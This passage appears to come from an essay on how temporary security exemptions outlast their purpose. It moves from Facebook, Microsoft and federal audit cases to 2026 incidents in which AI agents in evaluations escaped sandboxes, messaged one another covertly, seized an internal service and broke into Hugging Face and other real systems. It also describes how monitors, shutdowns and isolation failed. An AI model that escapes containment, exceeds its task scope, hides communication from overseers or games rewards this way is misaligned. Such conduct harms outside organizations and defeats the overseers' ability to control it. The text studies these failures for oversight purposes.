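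A test should end when the people running it have their answer. The department's account of these arrangements does not mention what Facebook was trying to find out. If an employee had written down the question in 2015, a reviewer could have asked for the answer in 2016, then ended the access or required a better reason for keeping it.

Other extensions look more like ordinary transitions. SC Magazine reported that in June 2018 Facebook told Congress about 61 app developers that had received extra time to comply with the new policy. All but one got a single extension of less than six months beyond May 2015, and an accessibility app called Serotek got eight months. These extensions had a purpose and a stated length, which makes them much easier to defend. It is unclear how the 61 developers relate to the department's "more than two dozen", since the two figures may count different arrangements.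 With a single register of exemptions, Facebook could have resolved this quickly. The department says nobody knows the full scale of the unauthorized data collection, at least partly because of poor record-keeping.

A later episode shows that access can continue after a company decides to end it. In late 2018 Facebook announced that it was winding down many of its data-sharing arrangements with partner companies. The following July, its vice-president for product partnerships, Archibong (2019), admitted in *Cleaning Up Data Access for Partners* that a dozen partners still had access. Two of them, Microsoft and Sony, could still get limited data about people's friends through old code. Facebook found this only after an outsider reported a bug, though Archibong wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

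On the same day, the FTC (2019), the American consumer regulator, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. The government's case also covered other matters, such as targeting advertising with phone numbers that people had provided for security, so the penalty can't be attributed to the extended access alone.

The entry for the end date should therefore state what the system will do automatically and who will check that it did. Fordham University's *Patching Exception Policy*, which covers delayed security updates, requires the owner of an expired exception to install the update, request a renewal or take the machine out of service. A renewal request can go unanswered for weeks, so the record should also state whether the exemption remains in force while the request is pending.

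Washington University in St. Louis' *Policy 114 Information Security Exceptions* requires the security office to review each exception at least once a year and document the result. The office can then regularly reconsider whether the exception is still appropriate, but the review doesn't end the exception by itself, as automatic expiry would.

### How long the arrangements lasted

The published dates are incomplete, and the gaps are informative.

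| Arrangement | Temporary decision | Reason lapsed | Discovery | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft test account without multi-factor authentication | Not published | Not published | 12 January 2024 | Unknown |
| Microsoft signing key left in use | 2021 | It had not clearly lapsed, but the key was due to retire in March 2021 | June 2023 | 2 years 3 months after the planned retirement |
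| Export-grade encryption | 1995 | 2000 | March 2015 | 15 years after the reason lapsed, 20 after the decision |
| Facebook's "beta test" access | Around April 2015 | Not published, but the general cut-off was 30 April 2015 | Access ended in June 2018 | 3 years 2 months after the cut-off |

Microsoft stopped rotating its signing keys because doing it by hand had gone wrong, and in 2023 the manual process may have been just as risky. A reviewer who asked only whether the reason still applied could honestly have said yes and let the pause continue. But the older the key got, the more time a thief would have had to steal it. An owner should therefore write down an end date and the evidence that would end the exemption, even when the reason seems likely to hold for years.

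### How often exemptions outlast their end dates

Four cases that ended badly cannot show how common the problem is, and nobody seems to have published a count of security exemptions that outlive their end dates. The closest figures come from audits of US government agencies, which must authorize their computer systems and periodically renew that authorization. These authorizations are ordinary permissions, not exemptions, but they can lapse unnoticed in the same way.

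One audit found that the Department of Homeland Security was running 136 programs on expired authorizations, some of them classified as secret or top secret, according to Federal News Network. An audit for the 2016 fiscal year found 79 unclassified systems in the same position, HSToday reported. The second figure leaves out classified systems, so the difference does not prove that the department improved. Without the total number of systems, neither count gives a rate. In these cases, the expiration date alone did not shut the systems down.

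The federal Office of Personnel Management provides a fuller example. In April 2015, its chief information officer put off all new authorizations and extended several that had expired or were about to, on the grounds that the agency was modernizing its systems. In November 2016, Edwards (2016) reported in *Inspector General* that an audit had found at least 18 systems without a valid authorization. Federal News Network later quoted an official in the inspector general's office who referred to systems "neglected as a result of the 2015 moratorium". The agency had suspended a routine protection while it waited for something better, as Microsoft did six years later.

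Replica Cyber, which sells security products and has an interest in making exceptions look dangerous, commissioned a 2026 survey of 200 American cybersecurity leaders. According to *Security exceptions are increasing cybersecurity risk, survey finds*, an article from Barracuda, another security company, all 200 worked for organizations that had granted at least one exception in the past year. Of these leaders, 63% described the exceptions as formal and 36% as informal workarounds. The article adds that far too many exceptions are permanent, but gives no number. It also calls 39% "well over two-thirds", an error that makes its other figures less trustworthy. If the 36% is roughly right, a large share of exemptions are probably never recorded, and an audit of the official register would miss them.

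By September 2024, Microsoft had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused apps, which gives some idea of how much can accumulate. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts the number of unused apps removed at 1.4 million. Most of these tenants and apps were probably harmless, and not all were exemptions, but no committee could have reviewed them one at a time. Microsoft now gives new test tenants a strictly enforced lifetime when it creates them. It also concluded that security foundations last only if they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited".

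Microsoft observed in its 2024 progress report that developers and operators tend to work around security requirements that get in the way of productivity. The exemption record has to be short, because people who need an exemption within hours will not fill in a ten-page form.

### A filled-in record

In a hypothetical case, an AI company wants to measure how well a new model can find flaws in software. Its misuse classifier, which blocks requests that look like hacking attempts, also blocks many of the test tasks, so the evaluation team asks to run the model without the classifier for two weeks. Real evaluations with safeguards off raise further difficulties, but the basic record of the exemption would fit on a page.

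| Entry | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Rule departed from | Every request to a model on the company's servers passes through the misuse classifier. All rules on access, logging and network connections still apply. |
| Reason | In a trial on 6 January 2027, the classifier blocked 212 of the 600 test tasks, so the team could not measure how well the model performs them. |
| Scope | The 212 blocked tasks, on one named version of the model and one test server, for four named people. It does not cover later versions or other work. |
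| Owner | Ruth Hanley, who leads the evaluation. Karim Osei takes over if she is away. Marta Lindqvist, the head of security, approved the exemption. |
| Compensating control | The test server has no internet connection. A security engineer checks this every morning, and someone outside the team reads 20 transcripts a day. |
| Evidence that would end it | The team finishes the 212 tasks, the engineer finds that the server has a connection, or a reader finds a request that is not one of the 212. |
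| End date | Monday 25 January 2027 at 09:00, two weeks after the start. |
| What happens on that date | Access to the unfiltered model stops automatically. The security engineer then sends one of the 212 tasks and confirms that the classifier blocks it. An extension needs a new record and Lindqvist's approval, and the classifier stays on while she decides. |

Writing down the reason made the exemption smaller. The team had wanted to run all 600 tasks without the classifier, but 388 of them got through it anyway, so only the 212 it blocked needed the exemption. On the last day, the engineer can check that the classifier is working again by confirming that it blocks those 212 tasks.

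Hanley runs the evaluation, so she is the person most likely to want more time. For that reason, unlike Mulloy at NASA, she cannot waive her own limit.

Suppose a new version of the model arrives on 18 January. Hanley's team will want to switch to it, but the exemption does not cover it. Lindqvist agreed to remove the classifier from a particular model, and the new version may be better at hacking. The team may find this annoying, since the server and the tasks are the same. Lindqvist might approve the change within an hour, but asking her ensures that she knows about it.

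Or suppose the team finishes on 20 January, five days before the exemption expires. Somebody will probably think of another experiment that would be easier without the classifier. Under the terms in the record, the exemption ends when the tasks are finished, so Hanley turns the classifier back on that afternoon, and anyone who wants to run another experiment without it has to make a new request.

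## Switching safeguards off for an evaluation

AI companies run tests like Hanley's, for the reason she wrote down. With the classifier on, a model that could solve all 600 of her tasks would score only 65%. A company needs to know what the model itself can do to decide how strong the classifier has to be. People may also find ways around the classifier after release, and the company wants to know beforehand what they would gain.

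In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of this kind and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found incidents in their own tests.

### Isolation as the substitute

In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the evaluation was testing hacking ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

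Isolation is an awkward substitute for safeguards in a hacking test, because the better a model does on the test, the more likely it is to be able to break out of the sandbox. Someone therefore has to check the sandbox again for each stronger model, even if it held the previous one.

The company runs the test to find out how good the model is at hacking, but it needs a rough estimate of this before it can choose a strong enough sandbox. It can get around this by first having its strongest existing model attack the sandbox under supervision, then giving the new model more time and computing power in stages.

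OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI had trained in May and June and never intended to release. If OpenAI checked the sandbox again for this model, the check missed weaknesses that the model later found. OpenAI also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. The sandbox therefore had to contain agents with more time to reason and fewer safeguards than any customer's.

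### Eight weeks of decisions

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The runs did not have the protections OpenAI uses in its products: classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, detailed instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. They also lacked the monitors OpenAI had for much of its training and internal coding work, which read a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works through a problem.

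The first warning came from other work on the same research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in May and found a way onto the internet by 26 May, neither of which OpenAI had intended. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access, which was direct evidence that the isolation had failed. Perhaps nobody connected this with the hacking tests because it came from training, but OpenAI has since accepted that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

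On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and to get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have dismissed the signs of hacking because they expected to see them during a hacking test. If so, the exemption also made the alarms that OpenAI had left on less effective.

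The agents kept using the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders had found it in June. But as at NASA, the warning had not reached the people in charge, and the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

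OpenAI's decision to restart its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July is the hardest in this history to defend. The responders had sensibly repaired the faults they had found, but the agents had just taken over part of OpenAI's own research systems. Before restarting, OpenAI needed evidence that the repaired isolation would withstand agents looking for another way out. The agents were on the internet again by the early hours of 8 July.

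The models got past their isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to find the test's answers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated the models' behavior with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and 700 of them had joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware that its models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they connected the two incidents and blocked the evaluation from starting again.

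The test was stopped nearly eight weeks after the sighting in May, 22 days after the June alert and 12 days after the restart. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. As with Facebook's data partners, someone had to check that the shutdown had happened.

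### What the missing protections would have caught

OpenAI later tested its production protections on material from the incident and concluded that its classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But a classifier that blocks hacking would also have blocked legitimate attempts at the tasks, so OpenAI could not have left it on and still measured what it wanted to measure.

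More importantly, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A monitor that only reads a model's activity doesn't stop the model from solving a task, so the test didn't require OpenAI to go without one. The exemption should have covered the classifiers and left the monitoring in place.

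OpenAI may never have decided to exempt the evaluation from monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It also estimates that the new monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watches. That is a good reason to be selective, but a test that combines a new model, hacking tasks and missing classifiers should have been a high priority for monitoring.

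The estimate calls for caution. While investigating, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognize the kinds of behavior it already knew had occurred, and a detector usually does well on an incident its makers have just studied. A page to the security team would also have helped only if the team had acted on it. On 27 June, staff let the run continue even though they had an alert and had traced it to the right evaluation.

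OpenAI's other experiments suggest that instructions can make a large difference. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production, the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. The second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. Both results are preliminary, but telling a model to stay inside the test takes little effort and need not stop it from solving the tasks.

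### A waived safeguard, a wrong setting and an unclear scope

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

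Anthropic had also switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring, but its isolation failed for a different reason. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, so Claude treated the real systems it found as part of a simulation, at least at first. In four of the runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

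OpenAI's agents found unintended flaws in its sandbox, but Irregular's test machine had an open internet connection from the start. Someone could have discovered this before the test by trying to open a website from that machine. OpenAI (2026) reported that the wrong setting had also affected Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, and that one model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

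Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance. A person can read every transcript of a small test such as Hanley's, but a large testing program needs automated monitoring of every run. It is encouraging that Anthropic's review found so few runs that went wrong, but worrying that no one looked until another company's announcement prompted them to.

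AISI's tests are harder to classify, because AISI deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It also disabled the classifiers. The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models AISI was testing, had taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

AISI told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the intended scope, and it considers the missing explanation a possible contributing cause. Two of the events involved Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In one, Sol reused an access token that another agent had left in public. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July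 and contained the activity within about an hour.

All of these testers had switched off classifiers to measure what a model could do. What differed was the protection they relied on instead.

| Tests | Internet access | What failed | What could have caught it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Not intended | The sandbox had unknown weaknesses, and staff let the test continue after warnings | Monitoring the runs and acting on the alerts |
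| Irregular's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Not intended, but open by mistake | Nobody checked the connection | Trying to reach the internet from the test machine before starting |
| AISI's simulated networks | Intended | The instructions did not explain how agents could use the internet | Writing down the permitted uses and watching for others |

The distinction matters because these problems need different fixes. Turning a classifier back on would probably have prevented much of the harm, but it would also have spoiled the tests. A company needs to have someone test its settings if one was wrong, or write a clearer scope if that was the problem. Stronger containment around AISI's test would have achieved little while AISI deliberately left the internet connection open.

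OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping a test. An exemption record should cover much the same things. Until then, a company could have kept excellent records of its own tests while knowing little about what it had allowed a partner to do.

### OpenAI's new rules and the September escape

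After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this form of training, models earn rewards for successful actions. OpenAI then decided case by case which research could resume. On 18 August, it announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

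On 7 August, OpenAI stated that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. It then added a stricter rule that required monitoring whenever anyone at the company used Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Work that had been acceptable with an earlier model had to stop until staff moved it to better isolated systems.

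OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. But OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical partly by running tests like ExploitGym, so this rule may take effect too late to cover the test. The monitoring rule is more practical because staff can apply it after a rough comparison with Sol.

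OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, although it does not name the people or roles in its public reports.

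Another incident soon tested the new arrangements. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and again paused training on its most advanced models. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI又停训了* (凤凰网, 2026).

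The detection worked well. The most serious alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got an answer from outside, and a person was looking into it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were confused about whether the run had stopped. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reported that the run continued for another two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes the rule allows for deciding whether to pause.

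凤凰网 reports that OpenAI had a separate system for spotting the kind of network traffic the agent used, but that system did not cover this training environment. Someone may have exempted the environment for a good reason, or nobody may have thought to include it. Either way, the gap remained a month after OpenAI had announced its improvements, and staff discovered it only when they investigated an escape.

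The August changes therefore helped but were not enough. Agents had been on the internet for more than a week before OpenAI stopped them in July, compared with less than three hours in September, when the known harm was much smaller. But OpenAI had promised better isolation as well as faster detection, and it acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The failed shutdown suggests that it had not tested the stopping procedure thoroughly enough under realistic conditions.

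Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that the September failure was the only one after the changes. Kahn describes it as the first the company had reported, and notes that OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before late July. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company had kept one of these quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The number of published incidents therefore depends partly on how willing a company is to publish them.

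OpenAI set a better condition for restarting this time. In July, it had fixed the known weaknesses and resumed within two days. In September, it said it would wait until it had confirmed the repair and done further red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI decided to begin a new run instead of restarting the one that had escaped. The pause lasted about four weeks.

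### Were the models to blame?

A rival explanation is that the main failure was in the models' alignment, or how closely they act as their developers intend. Switching off a classifier allows a model to attack another company but doesn't explain why it would. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the July attack: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

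There is good evidence for this explanation. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. During training, the research model had earned rewards for some kinds of cheating, and it tried more often to probe the systems around it. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but went ahead. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to join in, so the missing safeguards did not make the attack inevitable.

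The September escape strengthens the case. The agent was doing an ordinary search task, so no one needed to waive a safeguard to test its hacking skills. 千龙网 reports that OpenAI's training already penalized this kind of escape. Removing the exemption for hacking tests would not have prevented the escape.

Anthropic, by contrast, regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude that there was no internet connection and asked it to attack what it found. This explanation is mostly persuasive, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in it, and its models did not all behave the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, although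 it had already broken in. The tests differed, so the results do not show that newer models are safer.

The two explanations account for different parts of what happened. The models' alignment explains why hundreds of agents attacked a company unrelated to their task, but not why people who saw the warnings in May and June let the work go on, or why nobody was monitoring the test. Better alignment would have made those mistakes less harmful, and OpenAI is right to work on it.

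The alignment explanation, though, is a reason for more caution when deciding whether to approve an exemption. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, and testers often don't yet know how they behave under pressure, so a compensating control that depends on the model behaving well is a poor substitute for a safeguard against misbehavior.

### The exemption stayed

OpenAI ended its ExploitGym runs in July but continued testing models without classifiers, and the original reason for doing so remains valid. In its August technical report, OpenAI still described such testing as how it measures hacking ability and argued that the work needs strong isolation.

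OpenAI changed the compensating control. When it resumed training on 23 October, it had barred internet access for frontier-model training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes building offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack them. Those attacks uncovered new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for a company to find these weaknesses itself than to learn about them from Hugging Face, but they show that no one should treat the new isolation as permanently secure.

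By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandbox containment as the main protection during research, with closer monitoring of behavior once staff use a model internally and further protections once customers do. Testing without all production safeguards is therefore a standing part of OpenAI's model development. This is closer to promotion than to drift, because the company reconsidered the arrangement, explained it and tested the replacement protection. The approval should still be provisional for each new model.

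Hanley's record from the hypothetical case would need some changes to meet this standard. Her server has no internet connection, but OpenAI's sandbox had no direct connection either, so the record should list every service the server can reach. An engineer checks the connection only in the morning, so a model could stay online all night. An automatic monitor could stop the run sooner if someone tests the shutdown before the evaluation begins.

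The record also covers who can extend the exemption but not who can restart the test after an alarm. That should be Lindqvist, the head of security. Before allowing a restart, she should require both a repair of the fault that caused the alarm and the results of an attack on the repaired sandbox by a model at least as capable as the one Hanley wants to test. If no such model is available, she should insist on tighter limits and a person watching the run.

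## Keeping a model internal or limited to selected users

When Hanley's evaluation ends, her colleagues will probably want to use the new model to write code and run experiments faster. If the company gives it to them before deciding whether to release it publicly, the model goes from a two-week test into internal deployment, possibly with the same light safeguards it had during research.

Companies also impose temporary restrictions, such as releasing a model only to selected customers "for now". The customers left out complain, and the company earns nothing from them, so it faces steady pressure to end the restriction. It faces no such pressure to add a missing monitor to an internal tool, because hardly anyone outside the company knows the monitor is missing.

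### How far ahead the internal models are

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of public and internal models, with each internal model placed at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. The chart uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

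In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to compare internal and public models day by day from late February to late September. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic withdrew its public model Claude Fable 5. Brinton calculated the average from METR's scores.

A five-point gap means that Anthropic's staff had, on average, a model two to four months ahead of the public's. Around April, Anthropic estimated its progress at 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. At the slower rate, gaining 5 points takes 5 ÷ 15.5 × 12 ≈ 3.9 months, and at the faster rate it takes 5 ÷ 28.8 × 12 ≈ 2.1 months. With Claude Mythos Preview, the lead was towards the top of that range. Most employees could use an early version in late February, but the general public got nothing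 in the same class until 9 June, about three and a half months later.

A lead in benchmark points is only weak evidence of danger. Such a lead is also getting harder to measure, because Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of its benchmarks, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes.

METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report, published in May, used a more concrete measure, the time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models in February and March had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR judged that companies' internal models were likely at 16 hours or more. The range for the public figure is 5 to 61 hours, so the difference may not be real. The gap is clearer at an 80% success rate,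 which matters more for agents left to work alone. At that rate, public models had a horizon of about an hour and a half, and internal ones three to four hours.

Leaving out internal models also distorts estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models rule out that explanation. Including the latest of them raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times.

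METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is roughly right, other work starts to depend on an internal model almost as soon as staff get it, because they use it to build the next one. A manager who wanted to withdraw it would have to justify slowing the whole company. An internal model can therefore become a default within weeks, while it still has the safeguards somebody chose for a short experiment.

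### What is known about internal safeguards

OpenAI adds safeguards in stages, so its staff work with fewer of them than its customers do. Part of this difference is reasonable. OpenAI knows who its engineers are and can fire one who asks for help with a cyberattack, so it has less need for a classifier that refuses such requests.

A model kept internal has a greater need for a monitor, which can catch it doing something no engineer asked for. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

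Anthropic has addressed the risk of internal use partly by arguing that its models can't do certain things. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. An argument of this kind no longer applies once a better model arrives. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of too few staff and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since. But by then Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version of Mythos for more than two months, so the review covered a model that many of them had probably stopped using.

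Anthropic published its next risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's report described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company called it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

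Describing 1.97 as "not yet 2" is accurate but unhelpful. If a company wants a number to trigger a new decision, someone other than the people using the model should decide whether a result that close counts, and should do so quickly. METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered, and staff had had access to a newer model since late September.

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release don't represent how they have used the model. The day before the briefing, Chan had published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's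 chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

His evidence is stronger for tests than for everyday work. He said that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in recent incidents, but he did not name one. The incidents in which both companies have admitted that safeguards were missing happened during evaluations. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found are more relevant to his point because they affected the monitoring of agents across OpenAI. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records "super, super unreliable", so a company might not discover a problem later from its logs.

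### The limited releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers. Sacks complained that Anthropic had got everyone "really worried", but conceded that there was "some truth" in what it said about the model's hacking ability. Because Sacks was criticizing Anthropic, his concession suggests that its reason for the restriction was at least partly sound.

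On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A few days later, the Trump administration issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. On 26 June, O'Brien reports, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

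The more powerful model came back first, perhaps because the government reasoned that it could vet a small group of defenders but not the public. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks that other public models didn't also present. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that its work had "yielded significant progress" on the government's concerns. Without a published list of those concerns, outsiders could not tell how much progress would be enough.

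Fable later became publicly available again. In November Anthropic was still releasing separate Fable and Mythos models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the division that began with Project Glasswing looks lasting. A reviewer could reasonably ask Anthropic what would have to change for it to merge the two lines.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day Mythos 5 returned. At the administration's request, it limited the model to roughly 20 customers, whom officials had approved and OpenAI did not name. An executive order earlier that month had created a framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was supposed to be voluntary, but officials were still developing the framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

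OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and that it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks". It also gave its own reason for a phased release: the model might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. A restriction with two reasons needs an end condition for each, because officials could be satisfied while OpenAI was still unsure.

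By the end of September OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the limit on the original model no longer mattered much. But OpenAI had objected to the process, which can become the default even if no single restriction lasts long. If officials choose the first customers for every new model, companies will face a temporary limit several times a year. NASA granted waivers for the shuttle in much the same way, one flight at a time.

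Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the shortest restriction. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold the model from the public for now. Trusted cyber defenders got it first. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that paid API customers and subscribers to the expensive AI Ultra plan were next, but that Google had not confirmed a date for everyone else. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) explains that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough.

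Thirteen days later, on 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* (Moon, 2026) reported the same day that the model was also in Google's AI search mode. Google attached a condition and then acted on it, which OpenAI did not do with ChatGPT's content filter. But only Google can judge whether a model meets its "robust enough" standard. A reviewer would want to see the results that convinced the company before calling this promotion.

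| Model | Restriction | How it ended or where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organizations only, from 7 April | Anthropic launched Mythos 5, and Fable 5 for general use, nine weeks later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Offline from about 12 June | Returned to a small group on 26 June; Anthropic has since issued versions 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline from about 12 June | Still offline on 26 June; later returned, on a date that is unclear; version 5.2 followed on 9 November |
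| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 government-approved customers, from 26 June | OpenAI expected wider access within weeks, though the date is unclear; GPT-6.1 Sol was out by 30 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Trusted cyber defenders, from 30 September | General access on 13 October |

Neither OpenAI nor Google set a firm end date, but customers did not have to wait long for a comparable model, probably because of competition. Competition puts much less pressure on a company to strengthen the safeguards on a model that only its staff can use.

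### Keeping the best models inside for good

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed it was safe to release their companies' strongest models. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the companies could keep the models internal and sell products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics.

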